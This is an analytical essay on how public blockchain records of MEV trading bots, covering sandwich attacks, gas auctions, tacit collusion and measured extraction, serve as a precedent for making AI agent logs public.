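# Public Blockchain Records of Trading Bots as a Precedent for AI Agent Logs

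## What a blockchain shows about trading bots and what it leaves out

A public blockchain is a shared record of transactions that many computers keep in identical copies. Once the network has settled on an entry, it is almost impossible to alter, and anyone can read every entry back to the first. Since about 2018, when exchanges that run on blockchains began to attract large sums of money, programs called trading bots have found and executed trades on them without a person approving each one. Bots of the kinds described below seem to have generated almost half the volume on such exchanges on one blockchain, Ethereum, in 2022 ($328 billion out of $666 billion). This estimate from the data firm EigenPhi is cited in *Maximal Extractable Value* (2025), a review by the European Union's markets regulator, ESMA, which treats all figures in this area with caution. The public record of the bots' completed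 trades bears on whether automated agents behave better when all their actions are public, a question people now ask well outside finance.

The question has become practical because of AI agents, models that carry out tasks by calling tools and dealing with other systems. An agent log records an agent's actions so that others can check them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) would have developers log inputs, tool calls, outputs and the plans an agent rejected, so that "authorised parties" can reconstruct what happened. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) suggests an append-only ledger, with each entry cryptographically linked to the previous one so that tampering can be detected. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) anchors agents' logs on a blockchain, and *Right to History* (2026) borrows from Certificate Transparency, the public logs that list the certificates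 websites use to prove their identity. A public agent log would go further than most of these by letting everyone read the entries. Blockchains are the obvious precedent because they already combine tamper-resistant records that anyone can read with automated actors that have money at stake. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) states that "Blockchain does not make agents trustworthy," though it counts auditable records and persistent identifiers among the things blockchains can offer AI agents.

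Unlike some AI agents, a trading bot does not notice that people are watching it. Its operator, called a searcher, reads the ledger to see what rivals and victims can see, then rewrites the bot. If visibility changes how bots behave, it does so mostly through the searcher.

### From a bot's order to a permanent record

Most of the research concerns Ethereum, which launched in 2015 and stores programs as well as payments. These programs, called smart contracts, run as written whenever someone sends them a transaction. Exchanges built from smart contracts let people swap one digital token for another without a broker. Suppose a searcher's bot is watching two of these exchanges and finds a difference in price.

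The bot composes a transaction. Ethereum's guide *Transactions* lists the contents: the sender's address, the recipient's address (here, probably a smart contract that the searcher wrote for the purpose), an amount of money, input data with instructions for the contract, a running count of the sender's transactions, limits on the fee, and a signature. The signature proves that whoever holds the private key to the address authorised the transaction, but it doesn't reveal who that is.

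The fee depends on gas, Ethereum's unit of computation. A sender offers a gas price, which is a fee per unit, and whoever puts the transactions in order has a reason to favour high offers. *Maximal Extractable Value in Decentralized Finance* (Materwala, Naik and colleagues, 2024) explains that the price has had two parts since August 2021. The network destroys the base fee, and the priority fee goes to the producer of the block, the batch in which the transaction enters the record.

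The bot now broadcasts its transaction, which the network's computers pass to one another. The transaction waits in the mempool, the pool of broadcast transactions that are not yet in a block. Anyone can read a public mempool. Rival bots read it and may respond by offering higher fees, in what researchers call a priority gas auction. The searcher can also bypass the public mempool by sending the transaction privately to the firms that assemble blocks, which has grown popular.

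Those firms are block builders. *Becoming Immutable* (Canidio and Pahari, 2025) describes their work as a noisy auction. Each builder arranges pending transactions into a candidate block, attaches a payment and submits both to a relay, an intermediary that forwards the best-paying block to a validator. Validators have each locked up at least 32 ether, Ethereum's currency, as security for correct conduct, and the protocol picks one of them to propose the next block. A round lasts about twelve seconds. Builders may produce up to 5,000 candidates in that time, but only one is added to the chain. If it contains the bot's transaction, the trade executes. Other validators confirm the block over the following minutes until it counts as "finalized". By the guide's estimate, changing it after that would take an attack costing many billions of dollars.

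### Profit from the order of trades

Somebody in that chain decides which transactions go in and in what sequence, and the decision is worth money. A pseudonymous trader, pmcgoohan, warned about this on Reddit in August 2014, a year before Ethereum opened. Daian, Goldfeder and colleagues (2019), in *Flash Boys 2.0*, gave the profit its name, miner extractable value, after the miners who produced blocks at the time. Validators replaced miners in September 2022 and the M now stands for "maximal". Ethereum's page on *Maximal extractable value (MEV)* defines it as the most that anyone can extract from producing a block, beyond the standard reward and gas fees, by including, excluding and reordering transactions. Mancino and Sevim (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of the field, put the same thing formally. Given a starting state *s*₀ and a set *A* of pending transactions,

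MEV(*s*₀, *A*) = max profit(*s*₀, *σ*), taken over every ordering *σ* of every subset of *A*.

Maximal extractable value is the most profit someone could make with perfect information and full control of the block. Only the realised value, which searchers and block producers actually earn, can leave a trace on a ledger.

Arbitrage is the simplest way for a trading bot to make a profit. When a token costs less on one exchange than on another, a bot can buy it on the first and sell it on the second, and a smart contract can bundle the two trades so that either both happen or neither does. Daian and colleagues describe a case from 15 November 2018, when someone offered to buy an obscure token at ten times the market rate, probably by misplacing a decimal point. A bot bought the token elsewhere on the exchange, sold it into the mistaken offer within the same transaction, and gained about 0.79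 ether, then worth $267, for roughly $5 in fees.

Liquidation is part of lending. A borrower on a blockchain deposits collateral worth more than the loan, say $150 for every $100 borrowed. If prices fall and the collateral drops below the required ratio, the lending contract lets anyone repay part of the loan and take collateral at a discount, and bots race to do this first.

The sandwich attack is different because it needs a victim. *No Place to Hide* (Heimbach, Solmaz and colleagues, 2026) defines it as an attack in which the attacker trades in the same direction as the target just before it and reverses the position afterwards. It usually takes place on an automated market maker, an exchange that consists of a pool of two assets and a pricing rule. The textbook rule, which *How Much Must a Private Mempool Hide?* (2026) adopts for its analysis, keeps the product of the two reserves constant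 (*XY* = *k*). A buyer who adds *q* dollars to a pool with *X* dollars and *Y* ether therefore takes out *Yq*/(*X* + *q*) ether, and every purchase raises the price for the next buyer.

Suppose a pool holds 2,000,000 dollar tokens and 1,000 ether, so one ether costs $2,000. A trader submits an order to spend $20,000 on ether. A bot detects the order in the mempool and spends $10,000 on ether before the order executes.

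| Step | Dollars in pool | Ether in pool | Price of one ether |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2,000,000 | 1,000.00 | $2,000 |
| Bot buys with $10,000 | 2,010,000 | 995.02 | $2,020 |
| Trader buys with $20,000 | 2,030,000 | 985.22 | $2,060 |
| Bot sells its 4.98 ether | 2,019,801 | 990.20 | $2,040 |

Left alone, the trader would have received 9.90 ether, at an average price of $2,020. After the bot's purchase the same money buys 9.80 ether, at $2,040. The bot spent $10,000 and gets back $10,199, and its gain of $199 is almost exactly what the trader lost. (A swap fee of 0.3 percent would cut the gain to about $140, before gas.)

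The trader's slippage tolerance, the shortfall against the expected amount that the trader has agreed in advance to accept, keeps the bot from buying far more. Here the shortfall is 0.99 percent, so an order with a 1 percent tolerance goes through. A noticeably larger purchase by the bot would make the trader's order fail and leave the bot holding unwanted ether. The attack therefore depends on the direction, size and tolerance of an order that has not yet executed. *High-Frequency Trading on Decentralized On-Chain Exchanges* (2020) sets out the pool's state at each step and concludes that a rational attacker proceeds whenever the profit exceeds the costs.

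These activities are not equally harmful. Materwala and colleagues separate "value-creating" transactions, such as arbitrage that brings prices on different exchanges into line, from "value-diverting" ones that move money from a victim to a searcher. ESMA wants a finer division and points out that even useful arbitrage can crowd the network and raise fees for everyone. Still, the sandwich is the clearest harm and the best test of whether bots restrain themselves, while a drop in arbitrage would not be a sign of better behaviour.

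### What a reader of the ledger can and cannot see

For each transaction in an accepted block, a reader can see the sending and receiving addresses, the position in the block, the amounts moved, the fee and the input data. Failed transactions are also visible if a block included them. The ledger also holds the code of any smart contract involved, but only in compiled form, which people can barely read. Searchers commonly keep the readable source code private. Canidio and Pahari use this habit to identify them, classing an address as a searcher if it trades on these exchanges through a contract with undisclosed source code.

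Most of what bots attempt never reaches the blockchain. In the arbitrage of November 2018, two competing bots issued 42 and 43 versions of their transactions in about thirteen seconds, usually raising the gas price each time. The ledger holds one from each bot. To see the rest, Daian and colleagues had to run modified computers in several data centres for nine months and record the bids in real time. They saw the need for this equipment as a sign that the "transparency" such systems give their users is limited.

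The public record leaves out more now that builders run the auction in private. Canidio and Pahari obtained the discarded blocks that passed through one relay during less than eight minutes of trading on 3 December 2024. Including the winning blocks, they found 10,793 different transactions, about half of which eventually reached the ledger. One bot sent 1,873 transactions, of which 31 reached the ledger. Many of the others were presumably revisions of the same few trades, but a researcher with only the public record would have seen less than 2 percent of what that bot submitted through a single relay.

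The blockchain does not record deals and trades made elsewhere. If a bot buys ether from a pool and sells it on Binance, an exchange run by a company, the ledger shows only the purchase. Canidio and Pahari estimate the sale price by adding the fee the bot offered per unit of ether to the price it paid, which works only if the fee equals the profit the bot expected. Business ties also have to be inferred. Canidio and Pahari found 203 cases in which one bot sent economically identical transactions to two builders and offered, on average, 18 percent more to one of them. The favoured builder belongs to the trading firm Wintermute, and they infer that the bot is integrated with it. The inference is a good one, but the ledger does not record the relationship. It also does not show which wallet or relay service handled an ordinary user's order, and ESMA suspects that some of these services sell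 access to their customers' transactions without the customers knowing.

Intent is harder to infer, and how hard depends on the strategy. Daian and colleagues chose to study bundled arbitrage partly because its purpose is obvious, since buying and reselling a token in one step is clearly deliberate. A high fee, as ESMA notes, may come from a front-runner or from someone in a hurry. Two opposite trades around a third may be a sandwich or the by-product of a bot that trades in both directions all day. Heimbach and colleagues therefore count only bots with at least 100 apparent sandwiches, of which at least 60 percent made a profit and which account for at least a quarter of the bot's swaps. These thresholds are sensible, but they rest on assumptions about intent that the researchers had to supply. Even then, the target can be unclear. On Solana, another large blockchain, 36 percent of the sandwiches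 they identified enclose more than one possible victim. An agent log of the kind the Singapore Consensus describes, which includes goals and rejected plans, would reveal more about intent than any blockchain does, provided the agent records its reasoning honestly.

A blockchain address is a pseudonym that links actions to one another but not to a legal person. Daian and colleagues found that some victims had traced their losses to a particular bot and left messages on its public page, one asking whether the operator could "find it in your heart to send it back", but they could not sue an address. A searcher who dislikes the attention can also easily open a new address. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) makes the same point about AI agents on blockchains. ERC-8004, a proposed registry for such agents, gives each one a lasting "protocol identity" and a public history of feedback, but no "economic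 identity", meaning a fixed connection to whoever profits from it.

### Before execution and after it

A blockchain transaction can be public at two stages. While it waits in the public mempool, others can see it and act before it executes. Once it is in a block, it has already executed, so others can study it but can no longer trade ahead of it. The sandwich in the table depends on seeing a transaction before it executes, while the studies described so far depend largely on seeing transactions afterward.

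Whether an order is visible before it executes is separate from whether it is public afterwards, so blockchains have tried different combinations. On Ethereum, a user can send an order privately to builders, which hides it beforehand but leaves it just as public afterwards. Some services show bots an edited version of pending orders. One of them, MEVBlocker, removes the slippage tolerance, for reasons explained in the worked example. Tron, another blockchain, keeps a public mempool but tries to remove the advantage of seeing orders early by processing transactions in order of arrival.

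The network sometimes drops a block after its builder has broadcast it, which makes the private transactions inside readable while they are pending again. Heimbach and colleagues count 2,875 private Ethereum transactions that bots sandwiched after this happened. A long enough public record can also reveal what a trader will do next. On Base, a smaller network attached to Ethereum, they found attacks on traders so predictable that the attacker didn't need to see the pending order.

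Access is also less equal in practice than in principle. Daian and colleagues observe that computers in well-connected positions receive pending transactions earlier than others. ESMA says that many ordinary users may not know that a mempool exists, so it rejects the argument that front-running is impossible on a blockchain because everyone can see everything. This seems right, since a record that anyone may read mostly benefits the few specialists who read it within milliseconds.

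Readers of an AI agent's log that a company publishes a month later can only learn what the agent did, whereas a live feed of what it is about to do gives both readers and people who want to exploit the agent a chance to intervene.

### Four effects and the evidence for each

Visibility in a market of bots could restrain them, let outsiders analyse their conduct afterwards, help others copy them, or lead them to hide their activity. All four effects can happen at once, and each requires a different kind of evidence to show.

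Restraint means that bots do less harm because others can see what they do. The best evidence would be a fall in sandwich attacks after visibility increased and nothing else changed, or a searcher passing up profitable attacks that it would have made unseen. Both are hard to find because these ledgers have always been public, which leaves no earlier, less visible period for comparison. The nearest substitutes are episodes in which someone attached a penalty to conduct that was already visible. A low count of attacks is not enough to show restraint. Heimbach and colleagues found no persistent sandwich bots on Arbitrum and Monad, but the protections there resemble those of Base and Solana, where such bots do operate. They caution that attack counts measure what attackers do today, not what they could do. Known addresses that continue sandwich attacks for years in public view would be evidence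 against restraint, which is easier to recognise.

Later analysis can be judged by whether outsiders using the public record reach answers that agree with one another and hold up against private data or in court. Open data has not guaranteed agreement. Mancino and Sevim report a recent re-measurement of arbitrage and sandwiching on Ethereum, according to which earlier methods had counted too much or too little. It also matters how much of the analysis relied on the ledger and how much on a relay's private files or a researcher's own recordings.

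Copying takes two forms. In an imitation attack, a bot finds a profitable transaction in the mempool, replaces the beneficiary's address with its own and pays a higher fee to go first. Ethereum's documentation calls such bots "generalized frontrunners" and treats them as an ordinary part of the market. Researchers can look for real instances, or replay old transactions to see how often a copy would have been profitable. The slower form is learning a strategy from completed trades, and timing alone is weak evidence of it. In August 2017 members of Daian's team published a blog post about arbitrage on one exchange, and most of the bots that were profitable in 2019 had joined the market shortly after the post. The team believes it "inadvertently sparked" the trade in bots. If so, the newcomers learned from an explanation in plain English as well as from anything on the ledger, and a persuasive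 case for copying has to separate the effect of the post from the effect of the ledger.

When traders retreat from public view, a growing share of transactions enters blocks without appearing in the public mempool, or activity shifts to new addresses and to exchanges outside the blockchain. The first change can be measured only if someone recorded the mempool at the time, because the ledger does not show which route a transaction took. The bots' victims have a better reason to leave the mempool than the bots do. The retreat can also be partial. A completed on-chain trade reaches the ledger whichever route it took, so researchers can still study the trades of a searcher who left the mempool to avoid rival bots.

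## Theory: how bots bid when rivals can see their bids

In a priority gas auction, bots can see each other's bids during the auction, so a bot can respond to a rival's bid and the rival can anticipate the response. Daian and colleagues modelled this as a game to work out how profit-seeking bots should bid, then compared the result with auctions they had recorded. They conclude that visible bids can help bots cooperate with each other at the expense of the miners who collect the fees.

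### The auction as a game

In the model, two bots compete for the same arbitrage, which is worth one unit of money to whichever gets it. The model can take more players, but most of the recorded auctions came down to two. Either bot may bid at any moment and sees the other's bids after a short delay. It has to pause briefly between bids, because the network throttles senders who flood it. Each new bid must also exceed the bot's own previous bid by a minimum percentage. The default was 12.5 percent in Parity, which the paper calls the most common Ethereum software. A bot may outbid its rival by a tiny amount, as long as it raises its own previous bid by the minimum.

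The auction ends when a miner produces a block, and nobody knows when that will be. In 2019 blocks arrived at random, about 15 seconds apart on average. However long the auction has already lasted, the probability that it ends within the next *t* seconds is therefore

1 − e^(−*t*/15).

The losing bidder also pays, because miners usually include the losing transaction, and its sender owes a fee for the computation it used before failing. Economists call this an all-pay auction. When bidders can also keep raising their bids, it becomes a "dollar auction", in which people may bid more than a dollar to win a dollar because if they stop, they pay and get nothing.

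In a sealed-bid auction, by contrast, each bot bids once, in secret, and the loser pays nothing. If one bot bids 0.90, the other does better by bidding 0.91, and so on until both bid one step below the full value of the prize. Each bot then wins half the time and expects to earn half a step, so the miner gets nearly all of the prize's value. A visible auction with a fixed closing time would have the same result, because both bots would wait to bid until it was too late for the other to respond. Repeated bidding makes sense only because the auction might end at any moment.

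Making losers pay does not help bots that bid only once. *Quantifying the Value of Revert Protection* (Zhu, Wan and colleagues, 2024) analyses an auction for an opportunity worth *V*, in which each loser owes a fraction *r* of the base fee *g*. No set of fixed bids is stable, because at least one bot could always gain by changing its own. In the only equilibrium in which all bots behave alike, they choose their bids at random, sometimes stay out, and still have an expected profit of zero. With two bots, each stays out with probability *rg*/(*V* − *g* + *rg*). If the opportunity is worth twice the base fee and losers owe a fifth of that fee, each bot stays out one time in six, and the opportunity goes unclaimed in one auction in 36.

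### Schedules, replies and threats

The simplest strategy that Daian and colleagues saw in their recordings is blind raising. The bot ignores its rival and increases its own bid by a fixed percentage, often 12.5, 21 or 70 percent, at fixed intervals. Past a certain delay in seeing bids, this works better than reacting to them. If the rival takes longer to see a bid than the blind raiser takes to send the next one, every reply answers a bid that has already been raised.

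A bot can instead counterbid reactively, waiting until its rival overtakes it and then immediately making the smallest permitted bid that regains the lead. This works well with a fast connection, because a bot that keeps answering loses only if the block arrives in the short gap before its next bid. The bot stops once that bid would cost more than the prize plus the fee it would owe for losing, because losing is then cheaper than winning.

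Both strategies push the price up, and the bots would do better if they agreed to restrain their bids. They could agree in private, but they would have to identify themselves, which most searchers avoid. Daian and colleagues therefore ask whether cooperation could arise from the bids alone. In their grim-trigger strategy, a term from the theory of repeated games, the bots take turns raising their bids by a small, expected amount at expected times. If one bids early or too high, the other immediately bids the prize plus the cost of losing, which removes any profit from winning.

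The paper's Theorem 1 states that two bots following this strategy can be in a Nash equilibrium, where neither gains by departing from it alone, under conditions like those on Ethereum at the time. Measured turns lasted about 0.4 seconds, and bots took about 0.1 seconds to notice a rival's bid. A bot that waits for its turn then leads for 0.4 seconds, with a 2.6 percent chance that a block arrives in that time and it wins, and it can expect more turns afterward. A bot that jumps the queue leads for only 0.1 seconds before the punishment, so it has a 0.7 percent chance of winning and no prospect of profit after that. Waiting is better at every stage until the bids have used up the prize, which takes 17 rounds.

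Seventeen raises of 12.5 percent multiply a bid by 7.4, so the opening bid must be around 14 percent of the prize. A rough calculation from these figures suggests that the two bots would together keep somewhat more than a third of the prize on average, before subtracting the loser's costs. They would keep almost none of it in the sealed-bid auction.

Cooperation depends on bots noticing cheating quickly. Daian and colleagues also plot a case in which turns last two seconds and detection takes three, so a bot gains by acting out of turn. Each bot then expects the other to cheat on the next turn and prefers to cheat first, so cooperation breaks down from the last turn back to the first.

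The theorem covers only two bots and particular numbers. It shows that cooperation could hold, but not that bots will find it. It also assumes that a bot will carry out its threat, even though doing so gives up the bot's own remaining chance of profit. A program bidding only for profit might instead make a modest counterbid and keep bidding.

### The auction of 15 November 2018

The mistaken offer at ten times the market rate set off one of the recorded auctions. A bot made about 0.79 ether from the offer. The miner's block contained one bid from each bot. Gas prices are in gwei, or billionths of an ether.

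| | Winning bot | Losing bot |
|---|---|---|
| Gas price | 134.02 gwei | 133.76 gwei |
| Gas used | 113,265 | 33,547 |
| Fee in ether | 0.0152 | 0.0045 |
| Fee in dollars | $5.13 | $1.52 |

Together the two fees paid the miner 0.0197 ether, or $6.65, about 2.5 percent of the revenue from the arbitrage. The bots kept bidding because neither knew that the miner had already fixed the block's contents after five or six seconds. At 13.4 seconds the winning bot bid 7,716 gwei. If that bid had gone into the block, its fee would have been 0.87 ether, more than the arbitrage was worth.

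Such a bid can be rational because, as in a dollar auction, the loser also pays. If the bot's failed transaction had used as much gas as its rival's did, losing at 7,716 gwei would have cost it 0.26 ether. Winning at that price would have meant a net loss of less than 0.09 ether, so by then the bot was bidding to limit its losses. The same two programs could have paid the miner a fortieth of the prize or all of it, depending on when the miner stopped taking bids.

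The bids that Daian and colleagues published also give a clue to the bots' strategies. The losing bot opened at 25.00 gwei, and each of its later bids in their table fits a schedule of 15 percent raises. Twelve raises lead to 133.76 gwei, and 42 lead to its last bid, 8,856 gwei. It bid 133.76 more than half a second after its rival had bid 134.02. A bot responding to its rival would have bid higher, so this one seems to have been raising blindly, without reacting to the other's bids. After its opening bid, the winner's published bids are 0.2 percent above steps on the same schedule, so it was either tracking its rival or running an almost identical schedule of its own. Both bots raised about every 0.3 seconds, so they do not seem to have been patiently taking turns.

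The ledger contains none of this bidding, because the network discards a bid once its sender replaces it with a higher one. Someone with only the public record would see two bids a fraction of a gwei apart and a modest fee, and might conclude that the competition had been mild.

### What nine months of bids can establish

Daian and colleagues ran six modified computers that logged a transaction each time one of their network neighbours relayed it. The computers collected 708 million observations in nine months, but a single bid typically appeared hundreds of times. The team then grouped nearby bids into auctions and calculated each bot's median raise in each auction, which gave about 4,000 values. These were widely scattered at first, but over time almost all of them gathered at two levels, the 12.5 percent minimum and 15 percent.

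The team reads this as movement towards the cooperative equilibrium, in which small raises save money for both sides. They add that the average winner of a contested auction kept most of the revenue, as one would expect if bots were holding back. They say they are not claiming perfect cooperation, or even that the bots played the exact equilibrium in the theorem.

Even the modest version of the claim is open to doubt. A counterbidding bot raises by the smallest sufficient amount whether or not it is trying to cooperate, so convergence on the minimum fits rivalry about as well as cooperation. The recordings also show bots bidding more often and reacting faster as the months passed, whereas bots learning to cooperate should have sent fewer bids. High profits can arise without cooperation too, since a miner may settle on the contents of a block while bids are still low, as happened in November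 2018.

The 15 percent level is puzzling because, in theory, cooperating bots should prefer 12.5 percent. Ari Juels, one of Daian's co-authors, said in a talk that the team did not completely understand it. Perhaps some searchers copied each other's settings or picked a round number above the minimum.

The statistics also leave out bots that placed fewer than four bids in an auction, which might include the most cooperative ones. Most arbitrage opportunities were pursued by only one bot each. Daian and colleagues note that this could reflect private agreements, which their data cannot confirm. It could equally mean that nobody else had noticed the opportunity.

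Punishments would be much better evidence of tacit cooperation. It would be difficult to explain the bidding any other way if a bot jumped ahead of its turn, its rival immediately bid away the whole prize, and both then returned to small raises in later auctions. Daian and colleagues report no count of such episodes. Their data show that searchers adjusted their bots to the network's rules and to a race for speed, but it is unresolved whether they also adjusted them to each other's threats. The case for tacit cooperation therefore depends more on the model than on the observed bids.

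### Published prices and collusion

The economist George Stigler described the general mechanism in 1964. He argued that firms trying to keep prices high need to see what their rivals actually charge, because otherwise each is tempted to offer secret discounts. Denmark's competition authority inadvertently tested this idea in October 1993, when it decided to publish the prices that individual firms charged for ready-mixed concrete, hoping that builders would use them to bargain. *Government-Assisted Oligopoly Coordination?* (Albaek, Møllgaard and Overgaard, 1997) found that average prices for the reported grades rose by 15 to 20 percent within a year, while general inflation was 1 to 2 percent.

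The details favour Stigler's explanation. Around the city of Aarhus, where a few firms held nearly the whole market, prices rose by 20 to 25 percent between April and July 1994, just after the first figures came out. Firms' prices had differed by as much as 30 percent around the average, and that range shrank to between 2 and 4 percent. In Copenhagen, where the authority sampled only half the plants, prices rose far less. Albaek and colleagues also check whether demand or costs could explain the increase. Construction was recovering, but concrete output in 1994 was still below its 1991 level, and plants had plenty of spare capacity. The price of cement, the main raw material, had fallen.

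The study lacks a proper comparison. The authority refused to release its figures from before 1994, and no data were publicly available for regions where it published nothing, so the researchers could have missed a local cause. The authority seems to have reached the same conclusion as the researchers, since it stopped publishing the prices in 1996.

Concrete firms could not easily have set up such a system themselves. A firm that gives secret discounts has good reason to lie about them to its trade association, and Albaek and colleagues suggest that only a costly system of checks would have made the reports credible. The state solved that problem by gathering invoices. In a priority gas auction, rivals can trust each other's bids without such checks, because each bid is a signed transaction that a miner can execute.

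Economists disagree about whether market transparency is generally harmful. *Information Exchange, Market Transparency and Dynamic Oligopoly* (Overgaard and Møllgaard, 2007) describes this division and acknowledges the argument that better information helps firms plan, which also benefits buyers. In the Danish concrete market, buyers had little use for the information. Concrete sets within hours, so a typical builder had fewer than five plants within reach and could not threaten to go elsewhere. But the sellers competed with each other repeatedly and could act on the figures at once.

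### Known intentions and predators

Traders who can see each other's plans may collude against customers or miners, but they may also prey on a trader whose plans are visible. *Predatory Trading* (Brunnermeier and Pedersen, 2005) models a market in which a large trader in distress has to sell and the other traders know it. They sell at the same time, which pushes the price down further, and then buy back at the bottom.

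In their numerical example, two traders hold eight shares each at a price of 116, and every share sold lowers the price by 1. If the distressed trader could sell quietly, the price would fall to 108 and the eight shares would bring in 896. Instead, the other trader, the predator, sells its eight shares at the same time, so the price falls to 100 and the distressed trader gets only 864. When the predator buys its shares back, it has gained the 32 that the distressed trader lost. The sandwich attack works on the same principle, but the victim is an ordinary trader who only wanted to buy.

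Brunnermeier and Pedersen conclude that strict disclosure rules expose large funds to predators. Funds that expect disclosure take smaller positions. The danger is smaller if disclosure is delayed or describes the portfolio only in general terms. It is also smaller when more predators compete for the same victim, because each wants to start buying back before the others do. Information that must be disclosed should therefore reach as many people as possible. But if predators could see each other's trades, they might tacitly collude by punishing any who bought back too soon.

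Their model also allows the opposite outcome. When other traders have plenty of unused capital, announcing a sale attracts buyers who compete for the shares, and the seller does better than by keeping it secret. Traders call this sunshine trading. A small trader on an automated market maker doesn't benefit from announcing an order, because the pool's formula sets the price regardless of how many people see the order, and bots can work out from the slippage tolerance how much they can take.

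A visible plan can also harm a trader who is not in distress. *Battle of the Bots* (Lehar and Parlour, 2023) models a searcher who works to find arbitrage and a second party who works to spot the searcher's pending trade and take it. The harder the second party looks, the less effort the searcher finds worthwhile. The theft itself only moves money, but society loses the useful arbitrage that the searcher no longer looks for. Lehar and Parlour argue that a private route into the block may therefore raise total welfare if the arbitrage helps keep prices accurate.

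### Watching the action or watching the result

All these arguments concern third parties, such as rivals and predators, who misuse what they see. The classic argument for transparency concerns an agent and its employer. Bengt Holmström proved in 1979 that more information about an agent never hurts an employer who can tie pay to what they observe. *The Wrong Kind of Transparency* (Prat, 2005) shows how this can fail when the agent mainly wants to look competent.

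In a simple example, an expert must tell an employer which of two equally likely situations has arisen. Half of all experts are good. A good expert always recognises situation 1 but can only guess in situation 0, while a bad expert guesses in both. If the employer learns only whether the answer was right, experts report what they think and are right five times out of eight. If the employer also sees the answer itself, answering "1" suggests that an expert is good, so every expert has a reason to say it. The answers then carry no information, experts are right only half the time, and the employer can no longer tell who is good.

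Prat concludes that revealing consequences is safe but revealing actions can backfire, particularly before their consequences are known. This conformity effect hardly applies to trading bots, because a searcher usually keeps the profits and has no employer to impress, and so has little reason to make a bot look clever. Prat mentions the third-party problem in passing, noting that investment funds resist publishing their holdings in real time because competitors could imitate or anticipate their trades. A proposed American rule allowed a delay, usually of sixty days, to prevent this.

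### Who can punish whom

A supporter of open records could use much of this to argue the opposite, that secrecy protects cheats. In the grim-trigger equilibrium, two self-interested programs keep to a rule without a contract, a court or knowledge of each other's names, because each can observe what the other does and respond. If visibility can enforce a rule about raising bids, perhaps it can also enforce one against exploiting ordinary traders.

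The logic is sound, but it depends on conditions that are hard to meet. A bot in a priority gas auction has its own money at stake, notices a breach within a tenth of a second, and can retaliate in kind with a higher bid. The victim of a sandwich attack usually finds out after the trade has executed, if at all, and has no transaction to send that would cost the attacker anything. Other searchers could perhaps intervene, but they lost nothing in the attack and would probably rather have carried it out themselves. Anyone who wanted to punish the attacker later would also have to identify it, and a searcher can open a new address in moments. The grim trigger avoids this problem only because the punishment happens within the same auction.

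Visibility helps to enforce rules that suit whoever can both watch and retaliate, and the bots' victims can seldom do both. Danish concrete firms used it to punish discounters, at the expense of builders, and cooperating bots would use it to keep fees low, at the expense of miners. The person who misplaced the decimal point would have lost just as much if the two bots in November 2018 had cooperated perfectly.

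### Predictions for the later evidence

If this theory is right, publicity alone should do little to reduce sandwich attacks. Bots with known addresses should keep attacking publicly for as long as the attacks are profitable. A sustained fall in attacks would count against the theory if they were still possible and profitable and nobody was penalizing them.

Penalties should work better where someone controls something the offender needs and can withdraw it with little loss to themselves. Even then, the theory gives no reason to expect offenders to stop wanting to offend. They are likely to look for another name or another route, so the improvement should last only as long as the penalty is hard to avoid.

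Copying should do the most damage before execution, when a copy can still replace the original trade. Searchers with valuable trades and traders who fear sandwich attacks should therefore be willing to pay to keep their transactions out of the public mempool. Bots with fixed habits or known obligations should attract traders who exploit them, just as distressed funds do.

Private bidding should also shift most of the value of a contested opportunity to whoever produces the block, because bots that can't see each other's bids lose the means to cooperate. Searchers should keep a large share only of opportunities that rivals cannot find or reach. Daian and colleagues expected sealed bids to become the norm when validators replaced miners, partly because blocks would then arrive on a predictable schedule.

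Delaying publication should help against some of these harms more than others. Bots can't sandwich a trade that becomes visible only after it executes, but rivals may still be able to collude. The Danish authority usually published its prices about three months late, which was still soon enough for collusion among a few firms that met in the same market every week.

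## Long-run measurement: extraction continued and order flow moved out of public view

Anyone with a copy of the ledger can estimate what trading bots earn, and researchers have published estimates since 2019. In the first, Daian and colleagues counted a little over $6 million from bundled arbitrage, a figure Mancino and Sevim describe as a conservative minimum. Over the 32 months to August 2021, sandwich attacks, liquidations and arbitrage between on-chain exchanges earned 11,289 addresses an estimated $540.54 million. One opportunity was worth $4.1 million, or 616 times the reward a miner then received for producing a block. Opportunities that large threaten the ledger itself, because a miner with a tenth of the network's computing power can profit from rewriting recent blocks once an opportunity is worth more than about four times the reward.

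The rise in extraction does not show that publicity encouraged the bots, because trading on these exchanges grew enormously in those years and gave them far more to take. But the totals also provide no evidence that publicity deterred them.

The totals vary widely with the method. Mancino and Sevim also report that a search of more than 11 million Ethereum blocks found only $18.41 million in front-running profits, and that a recent re-measurement put arbitrage and sandwiching before September 2022 at about $675 million. Detection programs look for known patterns, so they miss new ones. Flashbots, an organisation that studies MEV and builds trading systems around it, concludes that a measured total can only approach the true one.

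Arbitrage between on-chain pools and exchanges such as Binance is hard to count because half of each trade happens off the ledger. *Measuring CEX-DEX Extracted Value and Searcher Profitability* (2025) identifies 7.2 million such trades between August 2023 and March 2025 and estimates that 19 searchers extracted $233.8 million from them. Because the sale prices are missing, the study assumes that each searcher sold at whatever time after the block would typically have earned that searcher the most, which may overstate the total. The growth is clearer, since there were 7.2 times as many of these trades per day in early 2025 as in the third quarter of 2023. This arbitrage deceives nobody and keeps on-chain prices up to date, but the people who fund the pools lose money to it, so a fall in sandwich attacks would not mean that bots were taking less overall.

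### Sandwich attacks on public orders since 2023

Heimbach and colleagues counted 1,786,785 sandwich attacks on publicly broadcast Ethereum trades from July 2023 to June 2026, or about 1,600 a day. They attribute the attacks to 195 bots, and a typical attack made around $10. One bot carried out 55 percent of them from an address anyone could look up, and the ten busiest carried out 84 percent. Researchers had already been describing the practice publicly for years, but the daily count began to fall sharply only in late 2024.

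The total depends on the requirement that sandwiches make up at least a quarter of a bot's swaps. It would be 2.74 million with a 10 percent threshold and 0.76 million with a 33 percent threshold. The drop at 33 percent is mostly due to excluding the busiest bot, whose share is 29.3 percent. The series is therefore much better evidence that attacks persisted and then declined than of how many there were.

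*Sandwiched and Silent* (Mancino and Rezzoli, 2025) used a different method, and its data show the start of the same decline. Sandwiched public trades fell 41 percent, from 86,906 in November 2024 to 50,980 in December. Total trading fell by about 13 percent and public trading by 19 percent, so a quieter market explains only part of the drop. The share of public trades that bots attacked fell from about one in 23 to one in 32.

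Ethereum's fees probably don't explain the longer decline, because they fell over the period, which made attacks cheaper and should have led to more of them. Changes in the bots' behavior might explain some of it. A new bot that mixed its attacks with slightly more ordinary trading than the busiest one did could fall below the threshold, and all its attacks would then disappear from the series.

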